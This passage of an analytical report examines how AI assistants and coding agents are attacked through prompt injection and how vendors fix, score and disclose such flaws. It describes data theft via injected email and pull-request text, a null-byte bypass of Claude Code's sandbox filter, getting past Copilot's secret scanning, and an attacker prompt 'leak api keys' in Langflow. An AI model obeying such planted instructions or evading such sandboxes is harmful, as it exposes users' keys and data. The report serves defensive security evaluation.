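| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | email or file | one ready-made address per character | not stated |

One explanation is that vendors are patching instances of a class of flaw they can't remove. Google describes its own work similarly. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one "solves" before moving on, and calls Google's quick configuration changes "point fixes". When EchoLeak became public, Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

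The other explanation is that researchers keep returning to a familiar target that pays well. Microsoft paid Rubrik $48,000 for ChatMate. Three teams found all seven flaws in the table, and each returned to a vendor whose assistant it had already broken. Researchers are probably also searching more than before, since the ReLeak team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts.

Both explanations can be true. Rewards and AI agents help people find flaws that already exist. An email could still make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data more than a year after the EchoLeak fix, however hard the ReLeak team had to search to find that out. Search effort matters more when comparing vendors. If researchers searched Copilot for five times as long as another assistant, finding five named flaws in Copilot and one in the other doesn't show that Copilot is weaker.

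Evaluators can learn more from which part of an attack comes back. If the original attack works again unchanged, the fix was faulty or somebody undid it. If the entry is the same and the exit is only slightly different, the vendor probably fixed one instance of the weakness and left similar ones open. An attack with a new entry and a new exit may only mean that the product is large and has many unrelated faults.

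ZombieAgent is strong evidence of a narrow fix because it attacked the same product through the same entry point as ShadowLeak, and defeated a rule that OpenAI had introduced to block the way ShadowLeak got data out. EchoLeak and ReLeak make a similar pair. Reprompt and SearchLeak are weaker evidence because they affected different products, and Varonis may have found SearchLeak before Microsoft finished repairing Reprompt. Researchers did not report an earlier attack working again unchanged in any of the seven cases. The narrow repairs therefore seem to hold, which gives some protection against attackers who only copy published attacks.

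It would also help to know how long each discovery took, because if vendors were running out of flaws to fix, the same team would need more time to find each new one. The teams haven't published their hours, so the complexity of the attacks has to serve as a rough substitute. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, judges that leaking data through web addresses is not a solved problem in ChatGPT, but that attacks have had to become more complex. The signs are less encouraging for Copilot, where a single investigation found three separate ways to get data out, which would be surprising if few were left.

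### Depletion and incomplete fixes in ordinary software

Researchers have long disagreed about whether ordinary software runs out of flaws as people find and fix them. Lbath and colleagues cite two studies with different results. Eric Rescorla found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature products. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that vulnerabilities declined in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited its code for years.

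Depletion is more likely when developers fix flaws faster than they add them. It may be unlikely in an AI assistant because the vendor keeps adding abilities, and each may give data another way out. ReLeak's document route required Copilot to create files, and the sandbox route required it to run code. An assistant whose abilities stayed the same for five years might behave more like OpenBSD.

Fixes in ordinary software are sometimes incomplete too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not completely remove the vulnerability. At that rate, a set of seven fixes would include at least one incomplete fix about 40% of the time (1 − 0.93⁷), so one case like ZombieAgent among seven named flaws would not be unusual. The comparison is rough, because people are more likely to name and write about flaws that recur, and because the 7% counts only fixes that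 left part of the same flaw in place. By that definition, a vendor could argue that ZombieAgent was a new flaw and that the ShadowLeak fix was complete.

Ordinary software also provides an example of developers removing a whole class of weakness. Memory-safety flaws occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, or uses memory it has already given up. In the programming languages C and C++, programmers must avoid these errors themselves. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent most of them by checking the program before or while it runs. By Google's count, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as its developers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages.

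No single patch could have produced that fall. Developers had been fixing individual memory errors for decades, and new ones kept appearing because the language still allowed them. The share could also fall because other kinds of flaw became more common, so a buyer would also want to see the number of memory-safety flaws fall. But a buyer can see from Android's record which kind of flaw is becoming rarer and connect this to a known change in how Google builds the product.

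### Design changes that could remove a class

The closest equivalent for assistants would be a rule in the surrounding software that holds whatever the model decides to do. Lists of approved sites are an attempt at this, but they have repeatedly failed because an approved site can pass data on or store it for an attacker, as Teams and Bing did with Copilot. Willison collects other examples. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could have stolen emails by getting them submitted to a form. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker with an account could collect the victim's files. Salesforce's approved list included an expired domain, which researchers bought.

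OpenAI had the same trouble with an early link check in ChatGPT. Tenable (2025) got past it with bing.com links, which the check trusted even though they redirected to other sites. OpenAI now checks the exact address rather than the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate program collects addresses from the public web without access to any user's data. ChatGPT may open an address automatically if it is in that collection, because an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. If the address isn't in the collection, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

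This rule covers many attacks, including ones nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on recognising malicious wording. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the same mechanism covers page visits in the Atlas browser and searches and page visits in Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. But a choice between several public addresses could in principle still carry information, as the choice between letters did in ZombieAgent, and a user may click through the warning. OpenAI also notes that the rule only covers data leaking through the address, so it doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop the agent from following harmful instructions there.

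Vendors can also close an entry point. In April 2025 Tenable reported that a prepared link could submit a prompt to ChatGPT automatically. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, OpenAI added protection against this, using information the browser sends about where a request came from, and finished rolling it out 15 days after the report. If an outside link can never submit a prompt, the prompt's wording no longer matters. A similar rule across all of Microsoft's assistants would probably have blocked Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch as Varonis demonstrated them, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak or ReLeak, which arrived by email.

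Stopping the email attacks would take a more disruptive change. Reddy and Gujral recommend never placing email from outside senders directly alongside the user's internal documents in what the model reads. Applied strictly, this would keep an attacker's instructions separate from the data the attacker wants. But Copilot could then no longer check whether a supplier's offer matches the company's budget, which is the kind of work people buy it for. Adopting memory-safe languages also took work, mainly retraining programmers and rewriting code, but it didn't require Android to give up features.

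There are very few published measurements of what these changes achieve. Gavish reports that training has made successful attacks on Gemini less frequent but gives no figures, and OpenAI's account of its address rule includes none either. To produce something like the Android series, vendors would have to label every flaw by its entry and exit and publish yearly counts. Outsiders can't label flaws this way from advisories as short as EchoLeak's, which is one sentence long and mentions neither the email nor the image.

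### Estimating how many flaws remain

If two teams independently search the same product for flaws, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in an assistant and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The first team found 5 of the second team's 15 flaws, or one third. If that third is typical, the first team's 20 flaws are a third of all the flaws in the product, which makes 60 in total. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

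20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so an estimated 30 remain. This estimate is uncertain because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 3 instead of 5 would give an estimated total of 100, and an overlap of 8 would give about 38.

The estimate tends to be too low when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones. Imagine an assistant with 100 flaws. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. On average, the results would be:

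| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by both teams | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31 flaws. The teams have found 27 different ones between them, so the estimate leaves about 4 undiscovered, when there are actually 73. Almost all of those are hard to find, but a patient attacker could still look for them.

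Teams that read each other's work also overlap more than independent ones would, which lowers the estimate further. Specialisation raises it by reducing overlap. Varonis's three Copilot flaws all begin with a link, while both of the EchoLeak team's discoveries begin with an email. Counting by entry point therefore gives these teams no overlap, and the formula has no finite answer. Counting by exit might produce an overlap, since SearchLeak and part of ReLeak both used Bing. The estimate thus depends on what counts as the same flaw, which is also the point in dispute with ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. The formula also requires the product to stay the same between the two searches, but vendors update hosted assistants all the time.

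Different finders sometimes discover the same or similar flaws. Anthropic did not pay Paul for reporting the gap in Claude's web tool, saying its own staff had already found it. After contacting OpenAI about the Bing links, Tenable learned that another researcher had published a similar way to bypass the same check. But a single overlap isn't useful without the total number of flaws each side found.

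For conventional software, the total number of flaws can be estimated very roughly from the rate at which other people rediscover privately held flaws, about 5.7% a year. If those flaws were typical, other people would find about 5.7% of all flaws in a year, and the total would be about 17 times the number they found. The real ratio is probably lower, because people who keep flaws secret are likely to prefer ones that are hard to find.

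Vendors could produce better estimates for their assistants. Google already checks new attack reports for duplicates, so it should be able to count the flaws found by its own testers, by outsiders, and by both. Publishing those three numbers each year, with a fixed definition of a duplicate, would give buyers a rough minimum number of undiscovered flaws.

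## What vendors accept, announce and leave unannounced

A flaw appears in a vendor's record only if the vendor accepts the report as a security issue and somebody then publishes it. Vendors set their own rules for both steps, and the rules vary enough that two equally secure assistants could have very different records.

### Which reports vendors accept

Vendors that want security reports usually publish a policy listing the products and kinds of flaw it covers. Those flaws are "in scope". A vendor may decline to fix any other flaw, pay for a report of it or even reply to the report.

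In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, selected from lists kept by the market-research firm Gartner. They sorted the contents of the 168 policy documents they found and used archived versions to trace 205 changes involving AI. They then compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents and 260 academic papers.

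Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, had no visible way to report a flaw, not even an email address. About 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that make AI models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a reporting channel. In the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, 72% pay for reports, but most AI vendors are younger and smaller.

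A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. The study covers policies only up to August 2025 and had no access to the terms of private reward programmes. Even so, someone who finds a prompt injection often can't tell in advance whether the vendor will treat it as a security flaw.

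Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies that named particular AI flaws put them in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
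| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These are small numbers. With only 14 mentions of prompt injection, at least 250 of the 264 vendors had no public rule about it.

Vendors readily accept reports that describe a flaw by its result, such as an attacker reading another customer's data. They are less consistent about reports that describe what the model did. A researcher could have reported EchoLeak as a leak of company data or as a model following instructions in a stranger's email, and the first description would have fitted more vendors' policies.

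Excluding jailbreaks is easier to defend than excluding prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user persuades the model to break the vendor's rules, for example on dangerous topics. Google explained that this affects only the user's own session and that preventing it fully "may be completely infeasible". In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider gives the instructions and the user is the victim. But the two can overlap, because an outsider may use jailbreak wording to get a hidden instruction obeyed. A vendor that discards every jailbreak report may therefore overlook part of a working attack.

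Eight vendors excluded AI vulnerability reports that did not demonstrate enough impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a language model. Five rejected attacks that could not be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said the flaws could not be patched.

Vendors are right to ask for evidence of impact, since anyone can make a chatbot write something odd. Requiring reliable reproduction, however, suits ordinary bugs better than language models. Suppose a malicious email works on an assistant 20% of the time, and an attacker sends it to 20 employees. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A reviewer who tried the email three times would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing it fail every time, and might then close the report.

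Excluding flaws because nobody can patch them distorts the record most, since buyers will have to live with these flaws. OpenAI told researchers that model security issues were poorly suited to its reward programme because they "cannot be fixed directly". OpenAI and GitHub were among eight vendors that sent AI reports to a separate address or form without a reward. Vendors may read and act on those reports, but outsiders cannot count them.

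Suppose two vendors each receive the same 20 reports, 12 about ordinary bugs and 8 about the model following injected instructions. The first vendor accepts all 20 and fixes 10 of the bugs and 2 of the injections, a fix rate of 60%. The second declares injections out of scope and fixes the same 10 bugs, which gives it a higher fix rate, 83%, even though it fixed fewer problems. Its record also doesn't show that anyone reported an injection. Over time it may receive fewer such reports, because researchers who work for rewards read the policy before choosing what to test.

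Vendors have been widening their policies to cover more attacks, usually some time after researchers described them. Academics published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Piao and colleagues caution that vendors may have accepted such reports earlier under general wording.

### Three coding agents and no CVE records

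A vendor can accept a report, pay for it and still publish nothing. This happened with Comment and Control, an attack that the security engineer Aonan Guan published in April 2026 with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

The attack targeted coding agents that run on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. Projects can set up an agent to start work automatically when someone proposes a change or reports a problem. On a public project, strangers can do both, so they can write text that the agent will read. The agent often also has access to secret keys it needs for its work.

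SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how the researchers took over three such agents. They put their instructions in the title of a proposed change for Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, and in comments for Google's Gemini CLI Action. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the comments included a fake "trusted content" section. For GitHub's Copilot Agent, they hid the instructions in text that the web page doesn't display, and a developer then had to assign the task to Copilot.

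The agents posted the stolen keys on GitHub itself, in comments or logs, so the attacker didn't need an outside server. GitHub had added three protections to Copilot that filtered the agent's environment, scanned for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan says he got past all three, in an account reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment and Control*.

The vendors confirmed the findings and paid for them:

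| Agent | Reward | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | rated the flaw critical and blocked one command |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | added warnings to the model's instructions |
| Copilot Agent | $500 | called it a known architectural limitation |

None of the vendors published a CVE record. Anthropic had received the report in October 2025, about six months before Guan went public. It did add a warning to the tool's documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes, according to Daily AI Bites' *AI agent security crisis*. The warning is useful to someone setting up the tool, but a team that had installed it months earlier would have had little reason to reread the documentation.

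The vendors had some reason to think a CVE record would fit badly, because a typical record identifies a safe version and here there may not have been one. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle against Anthropic's tool with different wording, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix. Google added warnings but did not change what the agent could do.

An advisory can be useful even when there is no safe version to install. Project owners could have removed secret keys from the agent's environment or stopped it from running on strangers' submissions. Only they could make those changes, so the usual argument against publishing an advisory, that users have nothing to do, didn't apply.

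The small rewards are also hard to reconcile with a critical rating. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than for most other flaws, and four paid less. A researcher who expects $100 for months of work may look for flaws elsewhere, which would leave the vendor with fewer reports and a cleaner record.

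### The Claude Code sandbox

Claude Code can run programs on the user's computer, and its network sandbox is supposed to limit which sites those programs can contact. The user supplies a list of permitted sites, and a filter checks every outgoing connection against it.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a way past the filter that Guan found. If the user permits any address ending in google.com, a malicious program can ask to connect to an address made of the attacker's site, an invisible character called a null byte, and ".google.com". The filter checks the end of the whole address and approves it. The operating system treats the null byte as the end of the text, so it connects to the attacker's site. An attacker could combine this with a prompt injection to make Claude Code run the malicious program and send out passwords or source code.

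Unusually, the start of the exposure window is known, because the flaw was present when the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic says it fixed the flaw in version 2.1.88, released on 31 March 2026, which makes the window 162 days. Guan says the fix came in version 2.1.90, released in April, which would make the window slightly longer.

Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, three days after the release that Anthropic says contained the fix. A table of report-to-fix times would omit this case or count it as zero days, although some users had been exposed for more than five months.

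*Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had already found and patched the flaw and had therefore closed Guan's report as a duplicate. The fix was in a public commit, a recorded change to the source code, which "anyone can view". Guan didn't dispute the timing, but objected that Anthropic had published no advisory, CVE record or changelog entry for the new version.

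Anthropic's reply is accurate, but a public commit is a poor way to tell users about a flaw. The change was in sandbox-runtime, a separate library that Claude Code uses. To learn of the flaw, a user would have had to follow that library's development and recognise what the change was for. An attacker has more reason to do that work than a customer. Anthropic published the commit on 27 March, so anyone watching had four days to exploit the flaw before the repaired Claude Code came out.

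An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get a record, CVE-2025-66479. If a user chose to block all outside connections, the sandbox treated that setting as allowing them all. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, 37 days after the sandbox's general release. The record names only the library. Guan asked for a record covering Claude Code as well, but Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library".

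There is a reasonable case for that refusal, because one mistake could produce hundreds of records if every product that used a faulty library got its own CVE number. But a customer who searches for flaws in Claude Code won't find a record filed under sandbox-runtime unless they know that Claude Code contains it. Anthropic controlled both and could have warned Claude Code users without creating a second number.

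Anthropic does announce some flaws in its sandbox. GitLab lists an Anthropic advisory for a different Claude Code flaw, which let malicious code inside the sandbox create a missing settings file and gain wider access at the next start. Outsiders reported that flaw and the one behind CVE-2025-66479, while Anthropic says it found the null-byte flaw itself. These cases fit a practice of publishing the flaws that outsiders find and fixing the rest without an announcement, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

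### Fixes that appear only in change logs

Vendors mention many security fixes in the change log, the list of changes that comes with each new version. In *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, Pik (2026) examined every Claude Code release from April to early June 2026 and found more than 30 security fixes, or at least three a week. Pik did the review for Backslash Security, a company that sells tools for monitoring coding agents.

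Several flaws affected rules that users or companies relied on to restrain the agent. Someone who allowed Claude Code to search for files with a common command also unknowingly allowed it to delete files and run other programs. A safeguard against erasing the user's home folder failed if the folder's name ended with a slash. One badly written entry in a company's list of permitted and forbidden connections made Claude Code ignore the whole list.

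The null-byte flaw isn't among the 30. Anthropic dates the fix to one version before the review period began, but Guan dates it to within the period, when the change log didn't mention it. The number of fixes listed in a change log is therefore a minimum for the number made.

Pik doesn't accuse Anthropic of hiding anything. Claude Code updates itself by default, so most users received the fixes without needing to read about them. The change log listed each problem and the version that fixed it, which is more than some formal advisories include. The review also credits Anthropic with patching quickly and documenting "more than anyone", and warns that vendors with fewer public fixes may simply disclose less. Backslash profits when customers worry about this problem, so its praise for Anthropic is probably sincere.

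Automatic updates don't help everyone. Some companies approve one version and stay on it for weeks, and others turn updates off because of regulation or because their computers have no internet connection. People who installed Claude Code through certain package managers must update it by hand. Even with automatic updates, a session that is already running keeps using the old version until it restarts.

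Delaying updates is often sensible. CyberScoop's *AI's constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) reports that developers typically wait a week or more before upgrading, because new versions can be unstable. Claude Code had about 30 updates in May 2026, so a team that waited a week would usually have been about seven versions behind. To decide whether to upgrade sooner, the team would need to know which versions contained urgent security fixes, and that is hard to tell from a change log that mixes them with new features.

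Users also can't learn from an update whether someone attacked them before they installed it. One fix was for companies that route Claude Code's traffic through their own gateway. Claude Code could send the gateway a user's personal Anthropic login token, and many gateways save such data in their logs. The new version stopped further leaks, but tokens already in the logs could remain usable until someone cancelled them. Pik advises affected companies to check their logs and replace the tokens, which they will do only if they hear about the problem.

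A late notice also limits how much of the vulnerable period users can check. On 20 May 2026, Guan advised people who had used the vulnerable sandbox settings on machines with passwords or keys to treat the whole 162-day period as a possible data leak. A company that keeps network logs for 90 days could then look back only to 19 February, so it would have records for about 40 of those days. An advisory on 31 March would have let it check 90.

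OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI is a useful comparison because it doesn't update itself. Rapoport (2026), in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, also written for Backslash, reviewed 14 releases from 30 April to 18 June 2026 and listed 12 groups of security fixes, none with a CVE record. Before one of these fixes, asking Codex to display the changes in an untrusted project could launch programs chosen by that project's author, so a user could be exposed just by inspecting the code before running it.

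Backslash tested another of the fixes on two versions of Codex. The older version accepted a connection labeled as coming from a malicious website, and the newer one rejected it. The fix was therefore real, and anyone still using the older version remained exposed to such connections.

OpenAI's release notes link to the developers' own explanation of each change, which often contains more detail than an advisory would. But because updates aren't automatic, users have to read the notes to learn about a flaw and see why they should install the fix.

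### CVE records for hosted assistants

Vendors of hosted assistants have an even simpler reason not to publish, because customers have nothing to install. For several years the CVE rules supported this practice. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed CVE numbers for cloud flaws if customers or other companies had to act. Microsoft therefore issued them mainly when it wanted someone to act.

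On 27 June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would start publishing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to act. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities* (2025) describes some of the resulting notices. In each, Microsoft says it has already fully dealt with the flaw. Microsoft has continued the practice. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41105* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft record for a flaw in its Azure monitoring service, with the tag for products available only as hosted services.

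This policy is probably why the public record contains official entries for EchoLeak and SearchLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers. But the policy covers only critical flaws, and Microsoft decides which flaws are critical. EchoLeak has two scores, one critical and one high, so whether the policy covers a flaw can depend on who rates it.

By contrast, OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to "server-side issues", according to the policy it published on 20 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A ChatGPT flaw like ShadowLeak, which OpenAI repaired on its own servers, would therefore normally get no number. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and flaws found through OpenAI's standard internal security processes.

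The exclusion of internal findings might explain why the Codex fixes had no CVE records, even though OpenAI distributes Codex to users. The fix for the inspection flaw cites an internal security ticket, but that doesn't establish who found the flaw. A user running an old version is equally exposed whether an employee or an outsider found it.

OpenAI's rule on hosted products seems to conflict with the CVE Program's ban on refusing a CVE number solely because a product is a cloud service. OpenAI could argue that it refuses numbers because users have nothing to do, not because of the type of technology. The word "generally" also leaves room for exceptions.

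Vendors that can assign numbers strongly influence such decisions because they usually get the first chance to assign one for their own products. If the vendor declines, another authorised organisation may assign a number, but it must first learn of the flaw.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic became one of the organisations authorised to assign CVE numbers, as Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. This could produce more records, because Anthropic no longer has to go through another organisation. Anthropic also now makes the first decision about cases like the null-byte flaw.

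### Why the number of CVE records misleads

AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026), a page on a site that tracks published flaws, listed 27 CVE records for Anthropic on 12 May. The site's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) listed one for OpenAI on 29 March. OpenAI's policy keeps most ChatGPT flaws out of the count, and within three months of 29 March the company shipped 12 groups of Codex security fixes with no CVE records. The difference between the two counts is therefore a poor measure of the products' relative security.

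Even the count for one product depends on where one looks. Another tracking site, Radical Notion, lists Claude Code under two slightly different vendor names. Its *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* page lists 34 records, and its *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* page lists 26. A buyer who searched under only one name could miss records, and one who added the two totals could count the same flaw twice.

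Suppose one vendor publishes 30 flaws in a year and another publishes 2. The number of flaws each has fixed equals the number published divided by the share of fixes it publishes. The first vendor publishes 75% of its fixes, so it fixed 40 flaws. The second doesn't reveal its share:

| Share of fixes the second vendor publishes | Flaws it fixed | Compared with the first vendor's 40 |
|---|---|---|
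| 50% | 4 | far fewer |
| 5% | 40 | the same |
| 2% | 100 | far more |

All three rows are consistent with the same two published flaws, so a buyer who knows only the counts, 30 and 2, can't tell which vendor fixed more flaws.

Even knowing the number of fixes wouldn't show which product is safer, because that number also depends on how hard people looked for flaws. After Anthropic and OpenAI began using AI to find flaws in important software, new high- and critical-severity CVE records in June 2026 reached more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before April, according to the research group Epoch AI.

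If the first vendor in the example had hired a large team to search its own product, its 40 fixes could mean that few easy flaws remain. The second may have fixed only four because nobody was looking, in which case most of its flaws could still be open to attackers. Buyers who favour the vendor with fewer CVE records would choose the second and give the first a reason to publish fewer next year.

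Buyers can learn more by asking vendors about their rules than by counting their records. They could ask whether prompt injection is in scope, whether the vendor publishes flaws its own staff find, and whether it tells customers about server-side fixes when data may already have leaked. A vendor could also report how many security fixes it shipped in the year and how many of them got an advisory. Those two numbers would replace the guesswork in the second vendor's row of the table.

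## Catalogues of exploited flaws and incident databases

Counts of CVE records depend heavily on what vendors choose to publish, so a buyer may prefer to look for evidence that someone has attacked a product. The usual place to look is the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Databases of AI incidents, compiled from news reports, cover a wider range of events, but their entries are checked less strictly.

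### How a flaw enters the KEV catalogue

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw. The flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and affected organisations must have a clear action to take, such as installing an update or removing the product.

CISA counts failed attempts to exploit a flaw, as well as attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems that researchers set up to attract attackers. It doesn't count scanning, security research or published demonstrations, so Aim's demonstration of EchoLeak couldn't have put that flaw in the catalogue.

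CISA doesn't always make its evidence public. SecurityWeek noted that some flaws in the catalogue had no apparent public reports of attacks, although CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited all of them. Federal agencies must deal with the listed flaws by a deadline. Under a directive CISA issued in June 2026, that deadline also depends on factors such as how exposed the affected system is.

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is small compared with the number of published flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November 2026, 45% more than in the same period of 2025. The number of published flaws grew faster. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. CISA's additions over those months equalled about 0.5% of new CVE records in 2025 and 0.3% in 2026. Since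 nearly all flaws across all kinds of software are missing from the catalogue, a product's absence from it is weak evidence of safety.

### Langflow

Some AI products are in the catalogue. The one with the clearest history is Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Many people run it on their own servers and have to update it themselves, as with an installed assistant. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) found six Langflow flaws in the catalogue's version of 27 August 2026:

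| Flaw | Added | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | May 2025 | run code without logging in |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | run code without logging in |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | hijack a user's session and run code |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | run another user's agent |
| CVE-2026-0770 | by 21 July 2026 | run code without logging in |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | gain full control without logging in |

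CISA can list a flaw long after researchers describe it. VPN Central's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* notes that researchers had described CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025, about five months before CISA added it. The July date for CVE-2026-0770 comes from social media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE 2026 0770*. For the newest entry, Field Effect's *langflow vulnerability chain active exploitation* and CrowdSec give 4 August, while The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) gives 5 August.

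CVE-2026-33017 is the best documented of the six. Langflow users can publish an agent for anyone to use, and a visitor's computer sends the server a request to prepare it, without a login. The server also accepted a description of the agent from the visitor, which could contain Python code that the server ran without a sandbox. An attacker could therefore take control of the server with a single request.

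Aviral Srivastava discovered the flaw while checking how Langflow's developers had fixed CVE-2025-3248, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). The same kind of weakness was still open at another address on the server. OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak likewise left open a similar route, which ZombieAgent used.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports an attack on Langflow about 20 hours after the flaw's advisory appeared on GitHub. The advisory was posted at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Within hours Sysdig, a cloud-security company, had set up decoy Langflow servers on several cloud services, and the first attack arrived at 16:04 the next day. Nobody had published attack code by then, but the advisory apparently gave the attackers all the information they needed, because it identified the vulnerable address and explained how code could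 get in.

The earliest requests came from four internet addresses. Each request ran a harmless command and sent back the result, which showed the attacker that the server was vulnerable. The requests were almost identical, so Sysdig thinks one operator probably sent them all. Over the next few hours, someone using different scripts read a file of user accounts and tried to install more software. About 25 hours after the advisory, an attacker began copying the server's settings, where a Langflow installation typically keeps its keys for AI services, cloud accounts and databases. Sysdig saw six addresses in 48 hours, which as few as two operators may have used.

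CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 March, eight days after the advisory and a week after the first attack, and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it. An organisation that waited for the listing before updating would have been open to attack for that week.

In June, Sysdig watched one operator use CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2026-55255 against the same server. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) explains that the second flaw let a logged-in user run someone else's agent by supplying its ID number. The operator inserted the prompt "leak api keys" into the hijacked agents to get the keys stored in them. CISA listed the second flaw 12 days after Sysdig first saw it exploited.

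Other Langflow flaws were under attack but not in the catalogue. CVE-2026-33497 let anyone read the secret key that Langflow uses to sign logins, which an attacker could then use to pose as the administrator. CrowdSec recorded attempts from 275 internet addresses in late August. It cautions that these were not confirmed break-ins and that one operator may have used many of the addresses. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, reported successful exploitation of another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, on 29 August and noted that CISA had not yet listed it. CISA may have needed more time, but a buyer who checked the catalogue that week would have found neither flaw.

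### Why hosted assistants are missing

No hosted assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot, appears to be in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws as of early December 2026. CISA's conditions for listing make this likely even if someone has attacked one.

A ChatGPT flaw would often fail the requirement for a CVE number, because OpenAI generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. Microsoft assigns more of them, but the public details may come late. All three ReLeak flaws in Copilot have numbers, but Infosecurity Magazine found that two of the records were still "reserved", with no published description.

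Evidence of attacks is harder to get for a hosted product. Researchers studied attacks on Langflow by installing it on decoy servers, which attackers found by scanning the internet. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a decoy copy of ChatGPT. Researchers could instead create a fake employee with a mailbox and an assistant, but an attacker would have to choose that mailbox as a target.

CISA's definition of exploitation also fits prompt injection poorly, because it requires reliable evidence that somebody executed "malicious code" on a system without the owner's permission. An email containing a few sentences isn't code in the usual sense, and the owner has given Copilot permission to read it. In practice, CISA seems to apply the definition more loosely. It listed CVE-2026-55255, which an attacker could exploit by sending another agent's ID number, so it would probably also accept a well-documented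 theft by prompt injection in an email.

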